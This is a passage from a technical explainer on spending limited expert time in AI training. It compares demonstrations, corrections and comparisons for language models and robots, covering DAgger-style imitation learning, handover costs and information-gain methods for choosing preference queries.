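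The researchers then trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and averaged the six models' scores. The average worked as well as the best single model for a simulated running robot, but no better than a typical single model for a two-legged walker. Giving more weight to the more certain models did not reliably fix this shortfall.

These experiments matched the amount of feedback but not the time needed to give it. An expert might rate an attempt in seconds but take several minutes to perform a better one, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be difficult to collect from people. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to how experts should use their time.

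*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback by fitting a single reward model to everything the expert has provided, rather than by averaging. It uses a formula for the probability of each kind of feedback under any given reward. For example, the probability of a stop grows as the system's mistakes accumulate. Multiplying these probabilities shows how well a reward explains all the feedback together, so nobody has to decide by hand how many ratings a demonstration is worth. In experiments that again used simulated feedback, this joint training did better than training on one kind alone, and the resulting policies were more robust to changes in their surroundings.

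People rate less consistently than programs do. In a study for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different ratings to attempts with similar true rewards, which a program would have rated alike. Policies trained on the human ratings were only slightly worse, but the study was small and tested only one method.

### Written answers or comparisons for language models

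For language models, a demonstration is an answer written by the expert. Developers usually train on written answers first and comparisons second. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of examples between the two. In more than 1,000 training runs, they tested budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples on summaries, helpful replies, precise instructions and school mathematics. Written answers made up all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none of each budget.

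With fewer than 1,000 examples, written answers alone did best. As the number of examples grew, the best mix included a larger share of comparisons. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them written answers did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters of them written answers.

Using only comparisons worked poorly, especially in mathematics. The untrained models often answered problems without showing any working, and DPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model made it hard for them to learn step-by-step solutions. Using a tenth of a 10,000-example budget for training on written solutions before the comparisons largely fixed this.

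Raghavendra and colleagues mostly counted examples, but they also considered prices. Published estimates were $0.50 to $1 for a written answer and $0.67 for a comparison. They also tested prices for a written answer ranging from one-fifth to ten times the price of a comparison. At most of these prices, it was still best to start with some written answers and spend more on comparisons as the budget grew. A lawyer who can compare two memos in ten minutes but needs eight hours to write one is well outside that range, because writing takes 48 times as long.

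The exact split may not matter much. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that for most tasks, splits covering 55% to 75% of the possible range came within 10% of the best result. This is compatible with the earlier finding that a bad split can waste thousands of examples, because when extra data bring only small improvements, making up a small loss in quality can take a lot of data.

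Wang and colleagues suggest testing five splits on a small model, from all comparisons to all written answers, and choosing the middle of the range that works well. In their tests, the chosen split brought a larger model within 5% of its best result 94% of the time. However, testing both extremes requires a full budget of written answers and a full budget of comparisons. The method saves computing but would take twice the expert time available, so it is practical only with existing or machine-generated examples. The researchers also excluded budgets below 5,000 examples from their main analysis because the results were too noisy, and most projects with scarce experts have budgets that small.

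At that scale, human comparisons may not be needed at all. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared equal spending on human examples, at an estimated $1.30 each, and on examples that language models had written and judged, at one or two cents each. For budgets up to $1,000, human examples never did better than synthetic ones at equal cost. With $13,000 of human examples, two of three models surpassed the best synthetic result on helpfulness, but none did on summaries. Mixing the two sources generally did not help.

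Training on a small set of human data could make a model worse. One model's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time before training and only 20% after training on 230 human examples. It needed about 6,000 examples to recover its original win rate. But another language model judged these results, and the tasks required no specialist knowledge. Machine judgments may be much less useful where the expert has knowledge that the judging model lacks.

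### A ten-hour budget

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft replies to patients' questions and has ten hours of a physician's time. It keeps one hour for testing. The table shows what the physician could produce in the other nine hours, using assumed times that the hospital should replace with its own measurements.

| Task | Time each | Number in nine hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write a reply | 6 min | 90 |
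| Correct a draft | 4 min | 135 |
| Mark the good and bad parts of a draft | 3 min | 180 |
| Compare two drafts | 2 min | 270 |

All of these numbers are far below 1,000, and Raghavendra and colleagues found that written answers did best below that point. But they and the later researchers started with models that had not been trained to answer questions. The hospital would probably start with a model that already writes fluent replies, which would weaken the argument for written answers.

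The physician could therefore spend the first half-hour marking ten drafts. If most are unusable, the remaining eight and a half hours should go to writing 85 replies. If the drafts are sound but show poor judgment in places, a reasonable plan is to spend two and a half hours writing 25 replies to the kinds of question the model handles worst, then six hours making 180 comparisons. Correcting drafts instead of writing from scratch would produce about 37 replies in the same two and a half hours. The comparisons should use different questions from the replies, because Raghavendra and colleagues got worse results in early experiments when they reused questions across the two stages. If the drafts are better than the physician could write, the physician should make comparisons instead of writing replies.

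In the last hour, the physician compares 30 pairs of replies, each with one reply from the old model and one from the new, without knowing which is which. Banerjee and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred human examples can make a model worse, so if the physician prefers the old model's replies more often, the hospital should keep the old model.

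## Imitation learning: how many demonstrations, and when to call the expert back

Each movement a robot makes changes what its cameras show next, whereas a model's reply to a patient doesn't change the question it was asked. If a mistake puts a cloned policy in a situation its recordings don't cover, as happened with the cloth-folding robots, its next movement is likely to be worse. The policy learns from situations the expert reached but has to act in those it reaches itself, a mismatch researchers call distribution shift.

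Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed the effect in two video games. In the first, a program learned to steer a kart from a person's joystick movements, on a track with no barriers. The person's laps were all much alike and showed little about how to get back from the edge, so adding more laps did not reduce the number of falls. In Super Mario Bros., the learned policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching one, so its demonstrations never showed how to get unstuck.

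In both games, the policy needed examples from the situations its own mistakes led to, and more hours of the same demonstrations would not have helped.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and a program trains a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. The policy performs the task, mistakes included, while the computer records every situation it reaches.
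3. The expert gives the right action for each recorded situation.
4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

With one lap per round, or about 1,000 labelled images, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell after 15. At five steering commands per second, 15 laps amount to about 50 minutes of labels.

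The expert can also take some of the actions in step 2, so that a poor early policy doesn't spend the whole round stuck in one place. In Mario, halving the expert's share of the actions after each round gave an average distance of 3,030 per stage, compared with 2,980 when the expert controlled only the first round. A full stage was about 4,250 long.

### How errors grow with the length of the task

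Suppose a task has T steps, a wrong step loses at most one point, and the copied policy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. Under the classical bound, behaviour cloning loses at most T²ε more points than the expert, because there are T opportunities for a first mistake and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. The bound for DAgger is uTε, where u is the most points one mistake can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover at once, u is about 1.

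For a 100-step task and a 1% error rate, the bounds on the average number of wrong steps are about 100 for cloning and 1 for DAgger, leaving out constants. The cloning bound guarantees nothing, since a policy can't get more than 100 of 100 steps wrong. Cloning can make far fewer mistakes than that. Even if the first mistake ruined every later step, the policy would get about 37 steps wrong on average. With a 0.1% error rate, it would get about five wrong, and doubling the task to 200 steps would raise that to about 19, almost four times as many.

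The comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. Its ε is the error rate in situations that the learner's own policies reach, which may be harder to get right than those the expert reaches. And if a mistake is irreversible, such as dropping a glass, u can be as large as T, in which case the advantage disappears.

### Is behaviour cloning enough?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that these bounds, long a standard argument for calling the expert back, support doing so less strongly than they seem to. The paper analysed cloning with the same logarithmic penalty used for reward models, applied to the probability the policy gave the expert's action.

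They counted attempts in which the copy departs from the expert at any point, rather than individual wrong steps. Until the first departure, both have faced the same situations, so the chance of a departure is the same whichever is in control. Drift therefore cannot inflate this count. Under certain conditions, the bound on the share of such attempts is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations and does not depend on the length of the task.

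Suppose a set of demonstrations brings the share down to 5%. On a 100-step task worth one point per step, the copy loses at most five points on average. On a 200-step task it loses at most ten, so the bound doubles instead of quadrupling. DAgger's bound also grows in proportion to length, and Foster and colleagues proved that under these conditions no interactive method can improve on cloning for every kind of policy. The older bound is still correct, but it assumes a fixed error rate per step, while the newer one assumes a fixed number of complete demonstrations.

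The result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the policy network can represent the expert's behaviour and uses the same parameters at every step. Almost all current systems meet the last condition. If the expert's actions vary, the guaranteed error falls only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Calling the expert back does not remove this problem in general.

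In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not lead to noticeably larger losses once the researchers rescaled the rewards so that long and short tasks were worth the same. Losses did grow with length in a bracket-matching task, because longer sequences needed a more complex expert. The experts in these tests were neural networks with the same architecture as the learners, so the learners were guaranteed to be able to represent them. A learner may not be able to represent a human expert, such as a person folding laundry.

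Foster and colleagues also identified cases where interaction can still help:

- **The policy can't represent the expert.** The expert may be reacting to something that the cameras miss. Errors can then compound again, although the researchers left open how much interaction helps.
- **The expert's behaviour is hard to copy but easy to correct.** In a two-step example, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but any mistake is simple to repair at the second step. DAgger needs only a few attempts to learn the repair, while cloning has to learn the complicated rule.
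- **The expert can say how much worse each alternative would be.** A learner that acts for itself can use this information to avoid costly mistakes without copying the expert exactly.
- **One unusual situation would reveal what the expert wants.** A learner can go there deliberately, but the expert's own demonstrations may never include it.

They describe some of these examples as contrived, and expect the practical benefits of interaction to depend on the problem.

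Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, reached a more favourable conclusion by counting costs differently. Foster and colleagues count whole attempts, so labelling all 1,000 steps of an attempt costs one unit. Li and Zhang count each labelled situation. Their method takes one random situation from the latest policy's attempt, asks the expert for the right action and updates the policy before asking again. They proved that this beats cloning for the same total cost if

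cost of one label / cost of one demonstrated step is much less than R/u

where R is the most reward an attempt can earn and u is again the cost of one mistake. If R is 100 and u is 5, a label has to cost much less than 20 demonstrated steps. That is a demanding condition when the expert is a person. Someone steering at five commands per second demonstrates a step every 0.2 seconds, so a label that takes four seconds to think about already costs 20 steps.

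On several of the four simulated movement tasks, the method matched or beat behavioral cloning with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks. Pretrained networks supplied the labels, so the experiments show that the method can reduce the number of labels needed, but they don't show whether it saves human experts time.

### Why experts can't label everything

The Mario experiment used labels for 5,000 situations in each of 20 rounds, or 100,000 labels in total. A planning program supplied the labels, but a person taking two seconds per label would need about 56 hours.

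The labels might also be poor. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that people steer badly when the car does not respond to them, as happens in DAgger while the policy drives. They add that constant labelling quickly exhausts a human driver. A policy's mistakes can also lead to situations so unlike normal driving that a person can't easily say what to do without taking the wheel.

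In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert watches the policy, takes control when something goes wrong and gives it back afterwards, so the expert makes every correction while actually in control. But the expert has to keep watching and, as with the Pong Blocker, waits longer for each mistake as the policy improves.

Alternatively, a program can call the expert. Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger trains a second network to predict whether the policy's action will differ from the expert's by more than a set threshold. They measured the difference as the squared gap between the two steering angles, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the policy would steer at 0.1 and the expert at 0.4, the squared gap is 0.09, so with a threshold of 0.05, control should pass to the expert. The network has to predict this without seeing the expert's action, so it first needs some expert driving to learn from. Only situations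 that it flags go into the new training data.

In a car-racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger and produced a policy that completed more laps without crashing. The expert was a program with full information about the simulator's state. The method is harder to use with human experts because, unlike the program, they lose time when control switches back and forth.

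### What a handover costs

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, noticed that SafeDAgger often gave control back after a moment and then asked for it again. Each handover interrupts whatever else the expert is doing. The expert has to get to the controls and work out what has gone wrong before starting to help. The total cost is

expert time = handovers × time per handover + time in control

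where the time per handover includes giving control back. Suppose each handover takes 20 seconds. Five handovers with 60 seconds of control in total cost 5 × 20 + 60 = 160 seconds. Two handovers with 80 seconds of control cost 2 × 20 + 80 = 120 seconds. The expert steers for longer in the second case but loses less time overall. The two plans break even at just under seven seconds per handover, so if the expert is already sitting at the controls, the five short interventions may be cheaper.

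LazyDAgger makes interventions longer and less frequent. It uses the same prediction as SafeDAgger to decide when to call the expert. Once the expert is in control, it compares the expert's actual actions with those the policy would have taken, and returns control only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. The lower threshold keeps control from switching back and forth when the difference hovers around a single value. During training, LazyDAgger also adds small random errors to the expert's actions, so that the expert demonstrates recoveries from a wider range of positions.

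In three simulated movement tasks with a trained network as the expert, LazyDAgger switched control between the learner and the expert 79%, 56% and 46% less often than SafeDAgger, and its policies performed as well or better. In the first task, it reduced the total burden on the expert regardless of how long a switch took. In the second and third, it did so only if a switch in either direction took longer than about four and eight actions, respectively.

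Hoque and colleagues then tested the rules with a human supervisor and a real robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. They trained the policy on 20 demonstrations and did not update it during the test, so this experiment measured how well the robot asked for help, not how fast it learned.

| Method | Successes in ten trials | Handovers per trial | Expert actions per trial |
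|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, no help | 0 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger's rule | 2 | 2.65 | 3.4 |
| LazyDAgger's rule | 8 | 1.05 | 4.3 |

SafeDAgger's rule often returned control to the robot before the expert had finished a difficult stage. LazyDAgger's rule needed about one more expert action per trial but fewer than half as many handovers, so it would save time overall if a handover took more than about half as long as an action. Ten trials give only rough success rates, but the difference between the two rules is large. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot needed help but did not call the expert.

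### Novelty and risk

A large gap between the policy's action and the expert's does not always matter. A gripper can take many routes through empty air, but a small error while it threads a ring onto a peg can ruin the attempt. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaced the predicted gap with two other tests.

To detect novelty, the program trains several policies on different random samples of the expert's data. The policies tend to agree in familiar situations, so if their proposed actions vary widely, the situation is probably unlike anything in the data.

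**Risk.** Another network estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task from its current position, giving less weight to success that would take longer. Risk is one minus that estimate. This test can catch a familiar situation that the robot handles badly, such as a ring wedged against the side of the peg.

ThriftyDAgger calls the expert if its estimate of either the state's novelty or the risk of failure is too high. It returns control to the policy when the policy's action is close to the expert's and the estimated risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold.

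The developer only has to specify how often the robot may call the expert, and the program sets the thresholds. For a target of 1% of steps, it sets each threshold so that only 1% of the situations seen so far exceed it. In the main experiment, the robot called because of novelty at 1.15% of steps and because of risk at 0.79%. Each rate is close to the target, but they add up to 1.94%, so a developer with a strict limit should probably enter about half the total rate they can accept.

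The experiment used a simulated ring-and-peg task, and a person gave corrections from a keyboard. Every method started from the same 30 demonstrations and then had 10,000 steps of practice. The table applies the burden formula to the published averages, which cover only successful training episodes. Burden is measured in units of the time one action takes.

| Method | Handovers per episode | Expert actions per episode | Expert time if a handover takes 10 actions | Expert time if a handover takes 60 actions | Success without help afterwards |
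|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 59 | 253 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 28 | 101 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | at least 117 | at least 117 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 52 | 96 | 73% |

HG-DAgger requires the expert to watch the whole episode, which lasts about 117 actions. Even with extra demonstrations to match the expert's corrections, behaviour cloning succeeded 24% of the time, so SafeDAgger's interventions brought no improvement over collecting more demonstrations.

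ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy, but its interventions were long, so it used less expert time than LazyDAgger only if a handover took longer than about 52 actions. Removing either the novelty test or the risk test lowered its success rate to 49%, about the same as LazyDAgger's.

A study with ten participants was closer to real working conditions. Each person supervised three simulated robots doing the peg task and played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed help, except under HG-DAgger, when they watched the robots continuously instead of playing. Each session lasted 350 steps.

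| Method | Tasks completed | Handovers | Expert actions | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | – |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, people took about 20 actions per completed task, compared with 43 for LazyDAgger and 78 for SafeDAgger. They also reported less frustration and mental load than with SafeDAgger or HG-DAgger. But they still steered a robot for about half the session, so one person could not have supervised many more robots as capable as these.

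The policy trained with ThriftyDAgger routed a cable around four pegs on a real surgical robot in 12 of 15 trials. The policy trained with HG-DAgger succeeded in 10 trials, and the one trained with behaviour cloning in none. A difference of two successes in 15 trials is too small to show whether ThriftyDAgger or HG-DAgger is more reliable, and both used similar amounts of expert steering. But unlike HG-DAgger, ThriftyDAgger did not require the expert to watch the robot the rest of the time.

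All these savings depend on the robot calling the expert when it needs help. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) has the robot call the expert when the force it measures differs from the force predicted, so that one expert can supervise several robots. *UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further and trains a program to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to give control back. A person remains as a safety backstop, which suggests that its developers do not expect the program to catch every failure.

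### How many demonstrations robots need

The number of demonstrations needed depends on the task, the variety of objects and how much the designers build into the system. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for several well-known systems. The table compares them with those for the paper's own system, MT3.

| System | Tasks | Demonstrations | Demonstrations per task |
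|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Z | 100 | about 26,000 | about 260 |
| RT-1 | 744 | about 130,000 | about 175 |
| MT-ACT | 38 | 7,500 | about 200 |
| ALOHA Unleashed (two-armed tasks) | – | – | about 8,000 |
| MT3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

MT3 needs so few demonstrations because it replays a recorded motion instead of training a network to produce the movement. It splits each task into getting into position and handling the object, and the demonstrator records only the second part. Given a new instruction, the program finds demonstrations of the same skill and picks the one whose object is most similar in shape and position. It then works out how the new object is placed, moves the gripper to the matching starting point and replays the motion.

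Recording one demonstration for each of the 1,000 tasks took 17 hours, or about one minute per task. At that pace, recording 175 to 250 demonstrations per task would take roughly 3,000 to 4,250 hours. The robot succeeded in 78% of trials on the tasks it had seen and in 68% on 100 tasks with new objects.

This saves expert time, but the robot can't adjust once the replay begins. It did well at wiping, stirring and grasping, where small errors rarely matter, but struggled with plugs, keys and fabric. Each task also involved only one arm interacting once with one object. Replay is therefore poorly suited to folding shorts.

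In controlled tests on smaller sets of tasks, MT3 did better with three demonstrations per task than every alternative did with 50. But MT3's gains levelled off as the number of demonstrations approached 50, while ordinary cloning was improving quickly, so the researchers expect cloning to overtake it with enough data.

They also found that using more varied tasks can make up for having fewer demonstrations. Ordinary cloning did about as well with 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks as with 600 spread over 12. The two sets of tasks differed, so the fourfold reduction is approximate. Still, an expert with two hours for recording should probably demonstrate on many different objects before repeating any of them, even if a program will later generate variations of each recording.

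### Corrections in 2026

Many developers now start with a robot policy that someone else has trained on a large collection of demonstrations, and the expert then fixes what goes wrong in a particular workplace. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) applies this idea to a policy trained on recordings of people wearing sensors. The recordings show how a person moved but not the commands a robot would need, so the first policy moves roughly correctly but fails at delicate contact. The developers then correct it with virtual-reality controllers. They found correcting it this way easier than steering the robot through the whole task.

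Murray, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlowDAgger*, tested how much a handful of corrections can improve a robot's policy. The policies they used turn random numbers, called noise, into a movement that suits the camera images. For any given image, the noise alone determines the movement. When a person corrects the robot, the program finds the noise that would have produced the corrected movement. A small network learns to supply such noise in similar situations, and the original policy stays unchanged. Half of each training batch comes from corrections and half from the robot's own successful runs, which keeps the small network from learning only from the corrected moments.

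On eight tasks with real robots, 5 to 20 episodes with corrections raised the average success rate from 48% to 77%. Retraining the whole policy on demonstrations reached 65%. Packing a toolbox improved most, from 13% to 80% after 10 episodes. Stacking blocks improved least, from 76% to 86%, and retraining on demonstrations did slightly better on that task.

Corrections beat extra demonstrations with only one of the three correction methods tested. On 12 simulated tasks with 50 extra episodes each, retraining on demonstrations raised success from 53% to 71%. FlowDAgger, which learns from corrections, reached 78%. Two other methods used the same kind of human-controlled corrections but learned from them differently, and they reached 68% and 64%. How the program learned from corrections therefore mattered at least as much as having them.

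Retraining the policy on 50 demonstrations of hammer use also reduced its average success on five other tasks from 96% to 2%, while FlowDAgger reduced it only to 88%. An expert who fixes one task by retraining may therefore have to spend more hours restoring the others. However, FlowDAgger can only bring out movements that the original policy can already produce. Murray and colleagues count episodes, not minutes, so the saving in expert time is uncertain.

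Repeated rounds of correction can reduce how much help a robot needs. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), people occasionally steered a robot as it inserted bread, hung up a cup and pushed a ball. After each round, the developers retrained the policy on the steered attempts. Success rates rose on all three tasks, while the amount of steering fell or stayed about the same.

DAgger assumes that the expert's answer is right, but a person who takes over a complicated robot in the middle of a movement may handle it badly. *ROVE* (2026) therefore treats interventions on humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad examples. It cites earlier work in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made a robot's hand jump and left the policy performing worse after the intervention. Giving the expert a few extra seconds to get ready would use more of their time at each handover, but could prevent a correction that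 makes the policy worse.

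## Selecting the comparisons that tell the learner most

A program usually chooses which pair the expert compares, whereas a person who takes over a robot decides what the correction will teach it. A poorly chosen pair wastes the expert's answer. To choose well, the program must track its uncertainty about the reward and estimate how much each possible comparison would reduce it.

### A probability for every candidate reward

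In Bayesian reward learning, that record is a probability distribution over possible reward functions, like the one in DemPref. After each answer, the program updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each reward function's probability by the probability of the answer under that function, then rescales the results so they sum to one.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, there are infinitely many possible sets of weights, so the program works with a random sample, often of 100 sets, in which more likely sets appear more often. For any pair of attempts, each sampled set gives a Bradley-Terry prediction of which one the expert will choose. The average of these predictions is the program's best guess. The spread among them shows how much the answer depends on things the program hasn't learned yet.

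There are usually many possible questions, since 1,000 recorded attempts make 499,500 pairs. Finding the best sequence of questions is generally impractical, so most programs choose one at a time. They score the available pairs, ask about the highest-scoring one, update the distribution and repeat.

### Four scoring rules

**Disagreement** is the variance of the candidate models' predictions. Christiano and colleagues used it with three reward models, and in their tests it sometimes did worse than random selection. Some versions instead compare only which attempt each model rates higher, so predictions of 51% and 49% for the same attempt count as just as much disagreement as predictions of 90% and 10%.

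**Volume removal** measures how much probability an answer eliminates. Suppose the program's average prediction is that the expert will choose attempt A with probability p. If the expert does choose A, the candidates' probabilities add up to p before rescaling, so the answer has removed 1 − p. If the expert chooses B, it has removed p. The expected amount is

p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

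which is largest, at 0.5, when p is 50%.

**Information gain** is the expected fall in the program's uncertainty about the reward, in bits. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, written H. For a yes-or-no answer with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This gives 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and none when the answer is certain.

**D-optimal design**, a method from the statistics of experiments, uses a single best estimate of the weights instead of a sample. In the form that Liu and colleagues give in their survey of RLHF, each answer adds p(1 − p) × d × dᵀ to a running total, where d lists the differences between the two attempts' features and dᵀ is the same list written as a row. The total is a square table with one row and one column per feature. The score is its determinant, a single number that grows as the range of weights compatible with the answers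 shrinks.

Suppose a robot's reward depends on its speed and its distance from people. Each question shows two paths that differ by two units in one of these features and not at all in the other, and the predicted answer is always 50-50. Each answer adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 to the matrix entry for the feature that differs. Ten questions about speed give entries of 10 and 0, and a determinant of 0, because the weight on distance is unknown. Nine questions about speed and one about distance give a determinant of 9, and five of each give 25.

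### Where the information comes from

The definition of information gain compares the program's uncertainty about the weights before and after the answer:

gain = H(weights) − average H(weights after the answer)

This is awkward to compute, because the program would have to work out a new distribution for every possible answer to every candidate question. There is an easier route. The joint uncertainty about the weights and the answer is the same whichever of them the program learns first:

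H(weights) + average H(answer once the weights are known) = H(answer) + average H(weights after the answer)

Rearranging gives

gain = H(answer) − average H(answer once the weights are known)

The first term on the right is the program's uncertainty about the expert's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known, which comes from the expert's own inconsistency. DemPref therefore looks for pairs that the expert finds easy to compare but whose answer the program can't predict.

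Suppose two hypotheses about what the expert wants are equally likely. If both predict a 50% chance that the expert will choose A, the uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. Knowing which hypothesis is true would not reduce it, so the information gain is zero. If one hypothesis predicts a 90% chance of A and the other predicts 10%, the average is still 50% and the uncertainty is again 1 bit. But knowing the true hypothesis would reduce it to 0.47 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

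The table applies three of the rules to these pairs and three others.

| Chance of choosing A under each hypothesis | Disagreement | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 95% and 95% | 0 | 0.10 | 0 bits |
| 70% and 30% | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.12 bits |
| 99% and 59% | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.21 bits |
| 90% and 10% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |

Volume removal gives the useless 50-50 pair the highest possible score. Scoring by disagreement avoids that mistake, but it gives the same score to a pair where the two hypotheses predict a 70% and a 30% chance that the expert picks A and a pair where they predict 99% and 59%. The second pair yields almost twice as much information, because if the expert picks B, the hypothesis that predicted 99% is almost certainly wrong.

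### A lower limit on the number of questions

The same arithmetic gives a minimum number of questions. Suppose a reward has ten weights, each initially anywhere in some range, and the developer wants to narrow each one to a sixteenth of its range. Picking one slice out of 16 takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so the ten weights need 40 bits. The developer would need at least 40 comparisons from an expert who never makes mistakes. If the best available questions are like the 90%-and-10% pair, the minimum is 40 / 0.53, which rounds up to 76.

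At ten minutes per comparison, 76 answers take nearly 13 hours. No method of choosing questions can lower that average unless it finds pairs that the expert answers more reliably. The real number will be higher because pairs that divide the remaining candidates so cleanly become harder to find. If randomly chosen pairs yielded 0.1 bits on average, the minimum would be 400 answers, or about 67 hours.

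Increasing precision requires fewer additional answers than adding weights. Narrowing each weight to one part in 32 takes 50 bits, or 95 answers, while doubling the number of weights from 10 to 20 takes 80 bits, or 151 answers. An expert short of time should therefore check the list of features for irrelevant ones before answering any questions, since each adds more questions.

### Pairs that nobody can tell apart

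In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed that the flaw in volume removal affects real questions. Suppose a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be right. Volume removal may lead it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. In principle this splits the range in half, but nobody can see the difference between the two speeds. A choice between 2 and 8 would split the range at the same point and be much easier to answer.

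Volume removal gives its maximum score to a question that shows the same path twice, because the predicted answer is exactly 50-50. The rule worked reasonably well in earlier research only because the search for questions usually stopped at another pair before finding identical ones. Information gain gives identical paths the lowest possible score and takes about as much computing as volume removal.

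Choosing one question at a time is also a reasonable shortcut for maximizing information gain. A guarantee from Bıyık and colleagues implies that about three times as many questions, chosen this way, yield at least 95% of the information in the best possible sequence. The guarantee assumes a fixed pool of questions and ignores sampling errors. Asking three times as many questions would take a lot of expert time, but that is the worst case.

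In simulations of four tasks, each with 100 randomly drawn reward functions, information gain learned the weights faster than volume removal. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes than with volume removal, especially on the early questions, but only slightly fewer than with randomly chosen pairs. Volume removal seeks out near-identical options and random selection doesn't, so much of the improvement in ease came from no longer seeking them out. Letting the simulated users answer "about equal" reduced mistakes further under both information gain and volume removal.

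Fifteen people then did two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into baskets, and 12 people did a reaching task with a real robot. In each task, each person answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced which question. People rated the questions from information gain as easier in all three tasks. In both simulated tasks, they also said significantly less often about these questions that they couldn't tell the options apart.

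At the end of the simulated tasks, each participant watched the behaviour learned from each set of their answers. They significantly preferred the behaviour learned through information gain, which is good evidence for choosing information gain over volume removal with real people. But the study had no group that answered random questions, so it doesn't show how many questions active learning saves. The participants also ranked the features in plain language before they started, which probably made their answers more consistent than a busy expert's.

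A more recent study with people suggests that very few questions can be enough to learn a simple reward. *CRED* (2026) tested a method that varies the robot's surroundings as well as the options being compared, and each participant answered six questions per task. The researchers told participants what the robot should prioritize so that the learned reward could be checked against a known one. On the tabletop task, the median correlation between the two was 0.97, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two competing methods. Six answers provide at most six bits of information, so such a result depends on having few features and well-chosen questions.

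### When close calls are worth asking about

A rule that avoids hard questions can miss information the developer needs. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near-ties are informative because they are ambiguous. They want a reward model that picks the right winner in every pair in a given collection, which is a different goal from learning the weights. Near-ties are the pairs the model is most likely to get wrong.

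One criticism of D-optimal design, and of a relative called G-optimal design that reduces the largest uncertainty in any prediction, is that they ignore whether it is already clear which option in a pair is better. Suppose the estimated difference in reward is 3 for one pair of summaries, with a margin of error of 2, and 0.2 for another pair, with a margin of 0.5. G-optimal design would select the first pair because its margin is larger, even though its difference lies between 1 and 5 and the better summary is not in doubt. The second pair's difference lies between −0.3 and 0.7, so either summary could be better.

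Zhao and Jun propose asking about the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − size of the estimated difference

which is −1 for the clear pair and 0.3 for the doubtful one. In an artificial problem with d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small difference ε and the others have a difference of 1, G-optimal design needs a number of answers that grows like d/ε². The new rule's number grows like d + 1/ε². With ten pairs and ε = 0.1, those expressions are 1,000 and 110, leaving out constants and logarithms. The saving comes from not questioning the nine easy pairs as intensively as the hard one.

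They also analysed a more elaborate algorithm and proved the first guarantee for this problem that depends on how hard the particular collection is, rather than covering only the worst case. Its main term depends on the pair with the largest ratio of squared uncertainty to squared difference in reward, once the questions are spread as well as possible. A collection of clear winners therefore needs far fewer answers than one with close calls. They proved a lower limit, too, on the number of answers needed by any method that is reliable on all such problems. If no difference in reward exceeds 3, so that experts prefer the better of the two at most 95% of the time, the guarantee's main term is within a factor of about three of the corresponding term in that limit.

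This guarantee is useful for understanding the problem but not for planning a labeling budget, because the algorithm begins with a warm-up phase that, by the paper's formula, takes more than a million answers for ten weights. The simpler rule has no warm-up phase. The paper reports that the new algorithms needed fewer labels than existing methods on real and synthetic data.

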